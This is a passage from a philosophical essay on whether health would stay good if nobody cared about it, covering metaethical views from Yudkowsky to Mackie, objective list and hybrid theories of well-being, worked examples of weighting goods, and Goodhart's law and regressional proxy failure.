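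Several philosophers told Yudkowsky that he seemed to be treating "right" as a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. He declines the label. He cares about the function and doesn't mind which word people use for it. Similarly, someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of geometry hasn't made a mistake about arithmetic.

The philosopher Richard Chappell had nevertheless read Yudkowsky's earlier posts in roughly this way. On his reading, "right" means something like "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things such as health and knowledge. It has that meaning because the speaker cares about those things, perhaps after some idealisation. Caring fixes what the word refers to but is not part of its meaning. In roughly the same way, Ruth's parents determined whom "Ruth" refers to, but someone who says that Ruth is tall isn't talking about her parents.

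On this reading, murder would still be wrong even if the speaker had a murderer's desires, because we describe that possibility in our own language. A murderer who valued killing for its own sake would speak a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right" was true. He and his victims would mean different things by the same words, much like the people in our world and the pill world.

Chappell thinks this account relocates the problem without solving it. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane defends it, and no further information would change either of their minds. They seem to disagree about whether abortion is wrong, but on this account "wrong" may refer to something different for each of them. Chappell also objects that, on this account, a person could know without investigation that her own fundamental values were right, since those values determine what "right" refers to.

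One answer to the second objection is that people can be mistaken about their own values. Someone who thinks she values only success may find she was wrong when her friend falls ill. Bob and Jane also have a reason to keep talking, because they can't be sure that no argument would ever move them. These are good answers for most real disputes. But Chappell stipulates that nothing would change Bob's or Jane's mind, and it still sounds odd to say that they don't disagree.

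### Human nature, proof and the meaning of "we"

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agrees with Yudkowsky about the pie but not about Clippy. He thinks Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, which neither logic nor physics supports. Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thinks the axioms of ethics come from biology. Like Aristotle, he thinks morality makes sense for social animals with certain needs and goals.

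A reader of Pigliucci's blog suggested that Yudkowsky would accept most of this, because human biology explains why people care about morality rather than paperclips. Pigliucci replied that Yudkowsky couldn't consistently accept it, because he had claimed that morality is logic "all the way down". The reader seems to have the stronger argument. Having ten fingers may explain why people count in tens, but it doesn't explain why ten is even. Similarly, evolution could explain why people ask whether a child is healthy, even if something else makes the answer true.

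Pigliucci's objection still matters for the test because, if the starting points of ethics come from human nature, we need to know what would happen to them if human nature changed. He could say that they would change too, so sickness might no longer be bad. Or he could say we should keep judging by human nature as it actually is, which would raise the same worry about relativism as Lewis's fixed version.

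Wei Dai makes a different objection in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they can accept its conclusion without worrying that someone will prove the opposite. People who argue about morality have no agreed method of proof, and a moral argument can usually be met with a counterargument. Dai therefore thinks moral reasoning is more like literary criticism than mathematics. A person might reach quite different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order or in a different mood. If so, there may be no single function that "right" refers to, even for one person.

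Pigliucci replies that logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a mathematical proof. He adds that people also dispute established empirical facts, such as climate change. His reply shows that Dai asks too much if he wants proofs, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about order and mood.

One of Dai's readers gave a better reply, which was that the followers of Pythagoras held odd beliefs about numbers and split into rival camps, but later mathematicians still made arithmetic rigorous. In the same discussion under *Morality Isn't Logical*, Yudkowsky conceded that he had no exact description of morality, though he still thinks one exists. His own moral arguments appeal to reasons that he hopes other people share. Dai answered that he had never claimed careful moral reasoning was impossible, only that nobody yet knows how to do it. He also suspected that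 human values are much more complicated than numbers, so we can't expect a simple theory to guide the search.

Dai is right that Yudkowsky has not shown that such a function exists. But the doubt seems less serious for health than for ethics as a whole. No order of arguments seems likely to persuade a sensible person that being ill is no worse than being well. The order might much more plausibly affect how much knowledge or friendship she would give up to stay healthy.

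Even if each person has a definite function, different people may not have the same one. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worried that human moral intuitions differ too widely to yield any common answer. Another replied that most people weigh the important things in much the same way, which is why Yudkowsky can keep using the example of saving a child. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a similar problem for theories like Lewis's. If a value is whatever produces a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when people's responses don't converge.

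People are probably alike enough to make "health is good" true for nearly all of them. They have similar bodies, and illness interferes with most of what anyone wants to do. But this agreement is a fact about people that could have been otherwise. It gives us no argument against a rare person who would remain indifferent to health after imagining everything we asked him to.

### Moore's open question

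Moore thought that any attempt to define goodness, whether by desires or by anything else, was bound to fail. His argument in *Principia Ethica*, known as the open question argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose "good" means the same as some description N, such as "pleasant".
2. Then asking whether something that is N is good would be as pointless as asking whether something that is N is N.
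3. But someone who fully understands both terms can sensibly ask whether a thing that is N is good.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as N.

Moore considered a definition very close to the one Lewis later used, that good things are what we desire to desire. He objected that we can still ask whether it is *good* to desire to desire a particular thing. This seems to be a real question, distinct from the question of what we desire.

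Moore's argument doesn't count against precise definitions of health, happiness or knowledge. We can sensibly ask whether it is good for every organ to function normally, but Boorse was defining health, not goodness. A doctor can use his definition to decide who is healthy without deciding whether being healthy is good.

The argument is a stronger objection to a definition of goodness itself, but it isn't decisive even there. Its second step is weak because a definition can be correct without being obvious. People knew roughly what it meant for a falling stone to have a certain speed at a given instant long before mathematicians found an exact definition. Someone who understood the word "speed" could have sensibly doubted that definition on first hearing it. Two terms can also differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do.

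Yudkowsky also explains why the question would still feel open. Even if someone wrote out the whole function behind a person's sense of rightness, the person wouldn't recognise it, because she can't directly see how her own brain works. She would read the description and still wonder whether what it picked out was really right. If he is correct, we should expect the question to feel open whether or not the definition is right, so the feeling is weak evidence against it. But people could use the same argument to defend a bad definition. A hedonist could claim that "good" means "pleasant" and that our brains merely fail to recognise it, so we would need some other reason to accept his definition.

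Svavarsdóttir considers a related objection to the dispositional theory, which is "So what?" Suppose an oracle tells a woman that she would be disposed to value solitude if she fully imagined it. She might reasonably feel that this doesn't settle whether solitude is worth having. Svavarsdóttir suggests that defenders of the theory should reply that the point of asking about value is to do the imagining and see how one responds, so hearing the answer from an oracle would be as unwelcome as learning the killer's name on the first page of a thriller.

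This is a good description of how people often think about what to do with their lives. It also suggests that Lewis's definition doesn't quite capture what people ordinarily mean by "value". Svavarsdóttir thinks the definition's defenders could accept this and offer it as a more useful replacement for the ordinary concept. The open question argument has much less force against a replacement, because it isn't meant to have the same meaning as the old word. The defenders would instead have to explain why we should change how we think.

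### The case for goodness that doesn't depend on attitudes

Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. On his kind of realism, whether something is good in itself doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, actual or ideal. If health is good in itself, it would stay good even after everyone stopped caring about it, and those people would be missing something.

Realism fits how people think when they are deciding what to care about. A woman who wonders whether her friend's illness matters thinks about what the illness is doing to her friend, not about her own desires. But Yudkowsky and defenders of the fixed version can explain this too, since they think our caring directs us to facts about the friend. To gain an advantage over them, the realist needs a case in which someone's attitudes seem mistaken in themselves.

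In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will hate it when it comes. It is natural to say that he has a reason to avoid the agony and is failing to respond to that reason.

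Lewis's theory can explain part of this reaction. If the man imagined Tuesday's agony vividly enough, he would probably begin to mind it, so his present indifference is a poor guide to what he values. The realist can then stipulate that no amount of imagining would change him. Many people will still think he is making a mistake, but others may find him so strange that they no longer trust their judgment of the case. Someone who doesn't mind being ill, and never will, is a less clear example, because he may have no later pain or regret to ignore.

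Realism also makes disagreement easy to understand. Bob and Jane are talking about the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong about it. The realist can also say that Clippy fails to respond to reasons that apply to it, whereas Yudkowsky can say only that Clippy's choices are unjustified by a standard that Clippy doesn't use.

The philosopher Claire Kirwin suggests that people resist realism largely because it often seems fine for us to value different things. If you like vanilla ice cream and I like peanut butter, it would be strange to insist that one of us is wrong. A realist can accept much of this variety, because there may be many good things and nobody has time for all of them. A violinist who spends little time on her fitness needn't deny that being fit is good. But that explanation doesn't cover a person who sees nothing good in health at all, and the realist has to say that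 he is wrong.

It is also hard to explain how people could know about such a property. Animals that didn't mind injury or illness would have left fewer descendants, so we would probably care about our health whether or not it was good in itself. The fact that nearly everyone cares about health therefore isn't strong evidence that health has a value independent of caring, though this doesn't prove that realism is false.

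Korsgaard's rationalism seems to give an answer similar to realism's, but without Moore's special property. If reasons can start from human needs as well as desires, a woman with pneumonia may still have a reason to get well even if nobody, including her, wants her to. Much then depends on whether we can describe her needs without mentioning anything that she or anyone else cares about.

### The case that nothing is good in itself

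The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that ordinary claims about value are supposed to hold independently of what anyone wants. But in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that nothing in the world makes such claims true. This view, known as an error theory, implies that sickness is not bad in itself even while people care about it, and that this would not change if they stopped caring.

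One of Mackie's two main arguments is that moral views differ between societies, and that differences in how people live explain this better than differences in how well they perceive moral facts. The other is that objective values would be strange, unlike anything else we know about, because merely knowing about one would have to give a person a reason to act, whatever she wanted. People's dislike of sickness and what they learned as children can also explain why they call it bad, so objective badness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

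Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette makes this view more persuasive. As Smith explains it, Foot first considers a man who should catch the noon train because he wants to go home. If he no longer wants to go home, it is no longer true that he should catch it. But a man who is cruel acts as he shouldn't even if kindness would serve none of his desires. This doesn't show that moral claims have a special authority, because etiquette has rules of the same kind. For example, the rule that a letter written in the third person needs a reply in the third person applies even to people who don't care about etiquette, yet nobody thinks that a man who breaks it is irrational.

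Smith distinguishes recognising a rule from embracing it. Clippy could presumably learn to predict exactly what humans call bad and still not care. An error theorist could therefore grant that sickness would still be bad by our standard in a world without caring, just as replying in the first person would still be bad manners. But he would deny that this gives the people in that world any reason to get well.

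Yudkowsky sees no reason to give up on rightness just because nothing physical makes an event right. In *The Meaning of Right*, he imagines a mind that looks at any group of objects and automatically sees the remainder when their number is divided by five. Seventeen apples would look the same to it in this respect as two. The remainder isn't an extra physical property of the apples, but it is still two and not three. Mackie could reply that the example leaves out what is strange about rightness, because a remainder doesn't give anyone a reason to act.

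Yudkowsky's argument that nihilism doesn't support despair is stronger. Even if saving a child has no label of rightness, it doesn't follow that the child's life has a label giving it a value of zero. An error theorist can agree, and she can still take a sick friend to hospital because she cares about him, without believing that health has any value of its own.

The error theory is simple, but it is true only if ordinary people mean something very ambitious when they talk about value. A father who says it would be bad if his daughter caught measles may not be claiming that this would give Clippy a reason to prevent it. The argument from strangeness may also rule out too much. If reasons that hold regardless of what we want are too strange to exist, then someone who doesn't care about evidence seems to have no reason to believe the error theory. Some error theorists accept this, and others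 say that reasons for belief are more like the rules of etiquette.

The table gives each view's answers for a world where people don't care about health as an end. It assumes that the realist and Korsgaard count health as a good to begin with.

| View | Would the sick still be sick? | Would sickness still be bad in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism based on present desires | Yes | No |
| Lewis's theory, varying version | Yes | Yes, if people would still value health after fully imagining it; otherwise no |
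| Lewis's theory, fixed version | Yes | Yes, by the standard of our actual dispositions |
| Yudkowsky's logical function | Yes | Yes, though nobody would be using the function |
| Korsgaard's rationalism | Yes | Probably, if people would still need health |
| Realism | Yes | Yes, whatever anyone's attitudes |
| Mackie's error theory | Yes | No, and it isn't now |

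## Choosing a list of goods and weighing them

People who believe health would stay good even if nobody cared about it still have to decide what else is good, as do people who think goodness depends on our dispositions. Objective list theorists offer different lists. Hooker's contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not health. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) also leaves out health, and proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

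### Why these goods and not others

Critics such as the philosopher Ben Bradley find such lists arbitrary. A theorist might assert, for example, that pleasure, knowledge and achievement are good for people but that virtue and meaning are not. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing compares this to saying that a liquid boils at 100°C because it is water, without knowing why water boils at that temperature. This partly explains the boiling point, but not satisfactorily.

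Fletcher replies with a distinction he adapts from the philosopher Roger Crisp. An enumerative theory states which things are good for people, and an explanatory theory states why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, enumerate wrong actions, whereas the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them is explanatory. Objective list theories are enumerative, and so is hedonism, which is a list with one entry. The desire theory, which says that things are good for a person because she wants them, is explanatory. To get a list from it, we would have to find out what she wants.

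The distinction helps to show that the critics' question is hard for every theory to answer. A hedonist has no informative explanation of why pleasure, and only pleasure, is good for people. A desire theorist has the same trouble explaining why wanting a thing makes it good for the person who wants it. Fletcher concludes that all explanations stop somewhere, and that a list theorist does nothing unusual by stopping at the list.

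Eden Lin objects that the distinction is less sharp than this. A hedonist can use pleasantness to explain why a holiday is good for someone, and a list theorist can say that publishing a paper is good for its author because it is an achievement. Prinzing agrees with Lin, but the point doesn't help the hedonist much, because we can still ask why pleasantness makes things good.

Fletcher's reply refutes the claim that only lists are arbitrary. But he leaves six claims unexplained, while the hedonist leaves one, and both must also claim that nothing else is good for us. If hedonism fitted our judgments about particular lives as well as his list does, its simplicity would be a reason to prefer it.

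The critics are also right that it is hard to find out what belongs on a list. Fletcher and Hooker recommend nearly the same test. They adapt Ross's comparison of two universes to compare two lives that differ in one candidate good. If the life with more of that good is better for the person living it, we check whether something already on the list explains the difference. Hooker uses this kind of reasoning to argue that friendship is more than a type of achievement, because a woman with many achievements and no friends would gain little from one more achievement but a great deal from one friend.

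The test doesn't always produce agreement. Fletcher includes virtue on his list, but Hooker leaves it off, partly because we feel sorry for people who have no friends or pleasure but not for wicked people merely because they lack virtue. Hooker admits that we might withhold sympathy for another reason, such as thinking that the wicked deserve to do badly.

### Goods that already involve caring

Each of Fletcher's six goods requires some favourable attitude in the person who has it. A friend has to feel affection, for example, and an achiever must have aimed at something. A person with plenty of these goods therefore could not be indifferent to everything in her life.

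On Fletcher's account, a good can benefit someone who doesn't want it. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If pleasure is good for people, any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him, even though he would rather not feel it. A person's attitudes help determine whether he has one of Fletcher's goods, but not whether it benefits him.

Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, objects that the connection between a person and her good is too weak if the good only has to involve favourable attitudes. A man who drifts into a friendship will want his friend to be happy, but he may never have wanted a friendship. An obsession also involves favourable attitudes, so involving them can't be enough to put something on the list.

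The feature also excludes health, since a body can work well without its owner having any attitude towards it. Fletcher could say that health matters because it makes happiness and achievement easier. Similarly, he suggests that knowledge may benefit people only when it fulfils an intellectual goal or exercises an intellectual virtue. Anyone confident that health is good for people in itself will probably see its omission as a reason to doubt the list.

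### Deriving the list from human nature

Perfectionists can account for health more easily, because they hold that a person does well by fulfilling her nature, as a coastal redwood does by growing several hundred feet tall. Prinzing thinks this idea works best as the second step of an explanation. Publishing a paper is good for a philosopher because it is an achievement, and achievements are good for him because he is by nature an agent who pursues goals. People are also living organisms, emotional beings and social beings, so health, happiness and close relationships are good for them too.

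But people disagree about human nature as much as they disagree about the list. Prinzing points out that a hedonist could say we are fundamentally subjects of experience, so only good experiences count. Someone else could say we are fundamentally valuers, so what matters is fulfilling our values. Prinzing's own account has roughly one aspect of human nature for each good he wants to include, which makes it hard to tell whether he chose the aspects or the goods first. Holding grudges also seems to come naturally to people, but few perfectionists would put it on the list. To leave it out, they have to judge which parts of our nature are worth fulfilling.

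Prinzing finds perfectionist reasoning in a dispute about deaf parents who do not want treatment that would let their deaf children hear. Some people object that an untreated child, however happy, will miss important parts of a human life, such as spoken language and music. The parents could answer that language and community are what is natural to human beings, and that their child will have both. Both sides can appeal to human nature, so the appeal doesn't settle the dispute.

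### Desirability and considered judgments

Reichlin offers a test that is supposed to avoid controversial theories of human nature. He thinks a good belongs on the list if and only if it is desirable, by which he means that it meets five conditions:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people welcome it once they have it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
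4. People who have overlooked its benefits can come to appreciate them.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Revenge fails the third condition, because the satisfaction soon fades. Health does well on all five conditions. Reichlin quotes a physician's description of health as "life lived in the silence of the organs". Healthy people hardly notice their health until they fall ill. His list also includes friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, and autonomy or freedom. He doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, because most pleasures don't satisfy people for long. He also leaves out virtue, because it too often goes unrewarded.

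His conditions exclude some bad candidates, but they don't separate terminal values from instrumental ones. Hooker mentions sleep as having only instrumental value, yet people want to sleep well, are glad when they do, benefit from sleep without noticing, and miss it badly when they can't get it. Similarly, when a woman falls ill and misses her work, her walks and being free of pain, it is hard to tell whether she also misses health itself.

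Reichlin also says that people's desires reveal that something is good but do not make it good. If so, his conditions are evidence of what belongs on the list but don't explain why it belongs there. He explains what makes things desirable by appealing to basic features of human nature, which brings him closer to the perfectionists than he intends.

A list theorist could instead rely directly on our considered judgments, the ones we still hold after careful thought. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that these judgments support several goods, such as loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. He sees no conceptual reason to expect only one thing to benefit people, and he thinks list theorists can identify a fairly definite set of goods.

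The obvious objection to relying on considered judgments is that careful people's judgments differ. Reichlin claims that friendship, knowledge and achievement are on every list, but knowledge is not on Fletcher's. Our judgments could also be products of our upbringing. These are good reasons to be cautious about the disputed items, but rejecting considered judgments altogether would leave everyone with little basis for deciding what is good for people. Critics of the desire theory rely on them too. Richard Kraut imagines a man who spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can, and expects us to judge that this does the man no good, however much he wants to do it.

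### Railton's requirement and the indifferent scholar

Suppose Edith is a scholar who wants only to finish her edition of some medieval charters. She is in excellent health but doesn't care about it. An objective list theorist who includes health on the list has to say that her health benefits her anyway.

Many philosophers object to the claim that something can be good for a person without appealing to him in any way. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected with what he would find at least somewhat attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of a person's good to suppose that it might fail to engage him in any such way.

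Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates the appeal of this requirement with a woman called Ann. Her job is tedious and meaningless to her, her family is manipulative, and her religion only makes her feel ashamed. It would be wrong to insist that these things are still good for her in themselves. But they also make her miserable, which may explain some of our reaction. Edith is a better test because she is merely uninterested in her health, which does her no harm.

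Philosophers often interpret Railton as saying that something is good for a person only if she values that very thing. On this interpretation, health is useful to Edith but not good for her in itself. The answer may change if the test is what she would value if fully rational and informed, because she might come to value health after vividly imagining a long illness. This second test is close to Lewis's theory, but it is a condition on what benefits one person rather than a definition of value.

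Fanciullo thinks that requiring people to value their own good is too strict. Babies can't value anything in the relevant sense, but their health is surely good for them. He also imagines someone who enjoys a life of dancing, eating, reading and playing but never values the enjoyment. Her life still seems better for her than one spent staring blankly at a wall. He proposes that a good need only have some connection with what a person feels positively about. If Edith enjoys climbing the stairs to the archive without losing her breath, health can be good for her even though she doesn't value it.

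This looser requirement fits more of our judgments, and almost everyone would meet it in the case of health. But a looser connection also makes it easier for a hedonist to reply that Edith benefits from enjoying the climb, and that her health only makes the enjoyment possible. If she enjoyed nothing connected with her health, Fanciullo's requirement would imply that her health was not good for her in itself.

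Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory has to allow that people can be alienated from their own well-being. Hedonists have to allow this for Fletcher's ascetic, and a simple desire theory has a similar result for Parfit's addict, who wishes he didn't want his drug. A list theorist who says that health benefits Edith is therefore accepting a kind of alienation that other theories also have to accept.

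### Requiring both worth and caring

Hybrid theorists think it isn't enough for well-being to care about something that isn't worth having, as the icicle fanatic does, or to have something worth having without caring about it, as Edith does. On the most common kind of hybrid theory, as Woodard explains in *Hybrid Theories*, something is part of a person's well-being if and only if it is objectively good and she engages with it in a suitable way, and these two facts also explain why it benefits her. Parfit raised this possibility at the end of his discussion of well-being in *Reasons and Persons*, but Heathwood (2020) notes that he didn't commit himself to any theory.

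Philosophers have proposed several kinds of engagement. Shelly Kagan says a person must take pleasure in the good things in her life. Joseph Raz says she must succeed in pursuing worthwhile goals, and Kraut says she must love something worth loving and be related to it in the right way. On all three views, Edith's edition can contribute to her well-being if the scholarship is worthwhile, but her health contributes only through its effects.

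Kagan's version has a more general difficulty with health. If healthy people hardly notice their health, they can't take much pleasure in it, so on his view it would be good in itself for very few of them. Robert Adams, who holds a similar view, allows the enjoyment to come later. A woman may be cold, tired and anxious throughout her swim across the English Channel but savour it afterwards. Someone recovering from an illness could perhaps savour her earlier years of health too. Requiring people to care about health rather than enjoy it would avoid the difficulty, because people can care about things they rarely think about.

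Hooker objects that either condition can be enough on its own. If a man discovers a drink he can savour before bed each night, his life goes slightly better, even though the drink has nothing to do with any worthwhile goal. Hooker also describes a woman who resents a relationship for years and then realises it was one of the best things in her life. He thinks the relationship benefited her all along, and would have even if she had died without realising it.

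A hybrid theorist can disagree about these cases. As Woodard points out, hedonists also deny that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone, and few people treat this as a decisive objection to hedonism. But a hybrid theorist has to reject two widespread judgments, one about idle pleasures and one about unappreciated goods.

A milder hybrid avoids this. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, explains that hybrid theories apply Moore's principle of organic unities to a good and a person's engagement with it. The principle doesn't require that each be worthless alone. In an encyclopedia article, Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, also discusses views on which each amplifies the value of the other. Let g be how good a thing is and c how much someone cares about it. The strict and milder versions could then be

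strict: benefit = g × c

milder: benefit = g + c + (g × c).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Edith's health has a g of 6 and a c of 0. She gets no benefit on the strict version and a benefit of 6 on the milder one. If her c rose to 1, the benefit would be 6 on the strict version and 13 on the milder one. The icicle fanatic, with a g of 0 and a c of 1, gets nothing on the strict version and 1 on the milder one. The milder version seems about right, since it allows that health does Edith some good but would do her more if she cared about it. The calculation depends on having a g for health to begin with, so hybrid theorists also need a list of goods.

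### What philosophers and the public choose

David Bourget and David Chalmers included a question about well-being in their 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. A little over half of those who answered favoured an objective list, about a fifth desire satisfaction, and fewer hedonism. The question had no separate option for hybrid theories. The result shows that list theories are popular among specialists, but not which goods those specialists would list. Fletcher and Hooker could have given the same answer despite their different lists.

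In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled a list of well over a hundred aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and other economists. They then asked roughly 4,600 Americans to choose between paired options that would improve different aspects of life by different amounts. Some questions were about the respondent's own life and others about national policies.

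Choices like these can reveal weights. If a woman is indifferent between gaining one point of health and two points of knowledge, a point of health is worth twice as much to her as a point of knowledge. The researchers combined many choices to estimate how much people valued a small improvement in each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction ranked high, as did aspects related to family, health, security, freedom, and living by one's values. Knowledge was not among the groups the researchers singled out.

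Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues followed this with *What Do People Want?* (2025), which used more than a million choices from about 3,400 people. Family well-being, financial security and health ranked near the top, and the researchers suggested that theories of well-being may overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction.

This is good evidence that people want much more than to feel good, but it doesn't show which goods they value for their own sake. Financial security ranks near the top, though hardly anyone would want it if it protected them from nothing. People who put their family's well-being first may be saying what they care about most, rather than what benefits them. The estimates also concern small improvements from where people are now. A healthy person might give up very little for slightly better health, yet think that losing their health would be a disaster.

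### Weighing two lives

A person who has chosen her list can still face hard choices between the items on it. Suppose her list contains only health, happiness and knowledge, and that she can score each from 0 to 10. Life A scores 6, 8 and 4 on them, and life B scores 7, 5 and 6. The simplest way to compare the lives is to give each good a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals are

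A = (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 4) = 6.2

B = (0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.2.

Small changes in the weights break the tie.

| Weight of health | Weight of happiness | Weight of knowledge | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Life A scores 3 points higher than life B on happiness, but 1 point lower on health and 2 points lower on knowledge. A is therefore better whenever three times the weight of happiness is more than the weight of health plus twice the weight of knowledge. If the weight of knowledge stays at 0.2 and the weights add up to 1, A is better when the weight of happiness is above 0.3, and B is better when it is below 0.3. Two people who agree on every score could still choose different lives because they weight happiness differently.

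The meaning of a weight depends on the scale it is applied to. If a researcher scored health from 0 to 20 instead, A would get 12 and B would get 14. With the original weights, B would win by 9.7 to 9.2, although nothing about either life had changed. She would have to halve the weight of health to restore the tie. To choose weights, we therefore have to ask how much a particular improvement in health is worth compared with a particular improvement in something else, rather than how important health is in general.

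Fixed weights also assume that each extra point is worth as much as the last. Hooker denies this. He imagines a choice between paying for your niece to have a pleasant week at the beach and paying for your nephew to take a week off work and finish his musical score. How much each would benefit depends partly on how much pleasure the niece already has and how much the nephew has already achieved. One way to allow for this is to take the square root of each score before applying the weights, so that a rise from 4 to 5 counts for more than a rise from 7 to 8. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B then scores slightly higher, 2.48 to 2.47, because its scores are more even. Other formulas are possible, and choosing how quickly extra points lose value is as much a judgment as choosing the weights.

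### Who should set the weights

If the two lives are open to one woman, it seems natural to let her set the weights. Reichlin's theory leaves room for this, since he doesn't rank his goods and expects different people to prioritize them differently. But a list theorist can think that she might get the weights wrong. Edith gives health no weight. If she gives happiness 0.3 and knowledge 0.7, she will choose B by 5.7 to 5.2. A doctor who gives health 0.8 and the other two goods 0.1 each would also choose B, by 6.7 to 6.0. They can agree about which life she should choose even if they still disagree about how much weight health should get.

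A government choosing between A and B for its citizens might use the average of their weights, as the work by Benjamin and colleagues suggests. But if half the citizens use the weights in the second row of the table and half use those in the third, the average is the first row, on which A and B are equally good, although every citizen thinks one of them is clearly better. The government would learn more by reporting how many citizens use each set of weights.

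Citizens' own weights may also be the wrong ones for deciding what people owe each other. T. M. Scanlon observes in a Tanner Lecture on well-being that moral arguments generally rely on standards shaped by ideas about what we can claim from one another, rather than on the standards people would use to evaluate their own lives. John Rawls, for example, proposed measuring people's shares by goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, and Amartya Sen proposed measuring what people are able to do and be, including being in good health. Scanlon's earlier paper *Preference and Urgency* (1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Other people may owe him help with food without owing him equal help with the monument, even though he would give the monument more weight.

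Edith could therefore have a claim to medical care that doesn't depend on how much she cares about her health. That claim wouldn't entitle anyone to force her to accept the care. As Fletcher points out, a list of what is good for people doesn't imply that others may impose those things on them.

### Whether the goods can be compared at all

Some philosophers doubt that there are any correct weights. Ross ranks virtue above any amount of pleasure. Ordinary weights can't represent this ranking, because under them enough pleasure would eventually outweigh a little virtue. Hooker raises the more modest possibility that no amount of idle pleasure is worth a significant amount of the other goods. We could still compare lives on these views by looking at the more important goods first and using pleasure only to break ties.

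Raz thinks that some goods can't be compared even in this way. Suppose a woman has thought hard about A and B and finds neither better. If they were equal, as the first row of the table implies, any improvement to A would make it better than B. Raising A's happiness score from 8 to 8.1, for example, raises its total from 6.2 to 6.23. But she might well say that such a small improvement still doesn't make A better, which would mean she hadn't judged them equal. Raz takes this pattern as a sign that A and B can't be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they may be comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse or equal, which she calls being on a par.

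Another possible explanation is that the woman doesn't know her weights exactly. If her weight for happiness is between 0.25 and 0.35, a tenth of a point of happiness won't settle which life is better by her standards. The pattern is therefore good evidence that people rarely have exact weights, but it only weakly supports the claim that the goods themselves can't be compared.

People can often choose between lives without exact weights. A third life with scores of 6, 5 and 4 would be worse than both A and B on any positive weights, because A and B each score at least as high on every good and higher on at least one. And if the woman is sure only that knowledge should get a weight of 0.2 and health at least 0.6, she can still choose B.

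## Choosing measures and noticing when they fail

Someone who has settled on a list of goods and some rough weights still has to find out how much of each good she has. She will usually rely on a proxy, a measure or simplified target that she uses in place of the good she cares about. A step count can stand in for health, a rating from 0 to 10 for happiness, and an exam mark for knowledge. Proxies are useful, and also fail, because they are simpler than the goods they stand for.

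In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave his law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point, perhaps earlier, warning that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

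### Choosing the highest score

Regressional failure happens because people with very high scores have usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose a hospital tests its trainee nurses' medical knowledge. Each score is the trainee's true level of knowledge plus an error, which depends on things like which questions came up:

score = truth + error.

Suppose the errors are unrelated to how much a trainee knows, and are spread around zero exactly as the trainees' knowledge is spread around its average. Nadia scores 4 points above average. If t is how far her knowledge is above average and e is her error, then t + e = 4. Since t and e vary in the same way and we know only their sum, their expected values are equal. We should therefore expect Nadia's knowledge to be 2 points above average.

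If knowledge and errors both follow normal curves, the general rule is

expected t = (points above average) × V(truth) / (V(truth) + V(error)),

where V is the variance, a measure of how spread out something is. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half.

Manheim and Garrabrant think this failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to beat, because we can correct for it using probability theory. Halving every trainee's distance from the average wouldn't change who comes first, so the correction matters mainly when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose Tom averages 3 points above the rest over ten tests. Averaging ten independent errors cuts their variance to a tenth, so we should expect his knowledge to be 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7 points, above average. The hospital should therefore prefer Tom to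 Nadia, even though her score is higher.

The damage also depends on how large the errors can get. If the marking software occasionally gives someone 50 extra points by mistake, most of the very highest scores will come from software faults. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the largest discrepancies between the measure and the goal are distributed.

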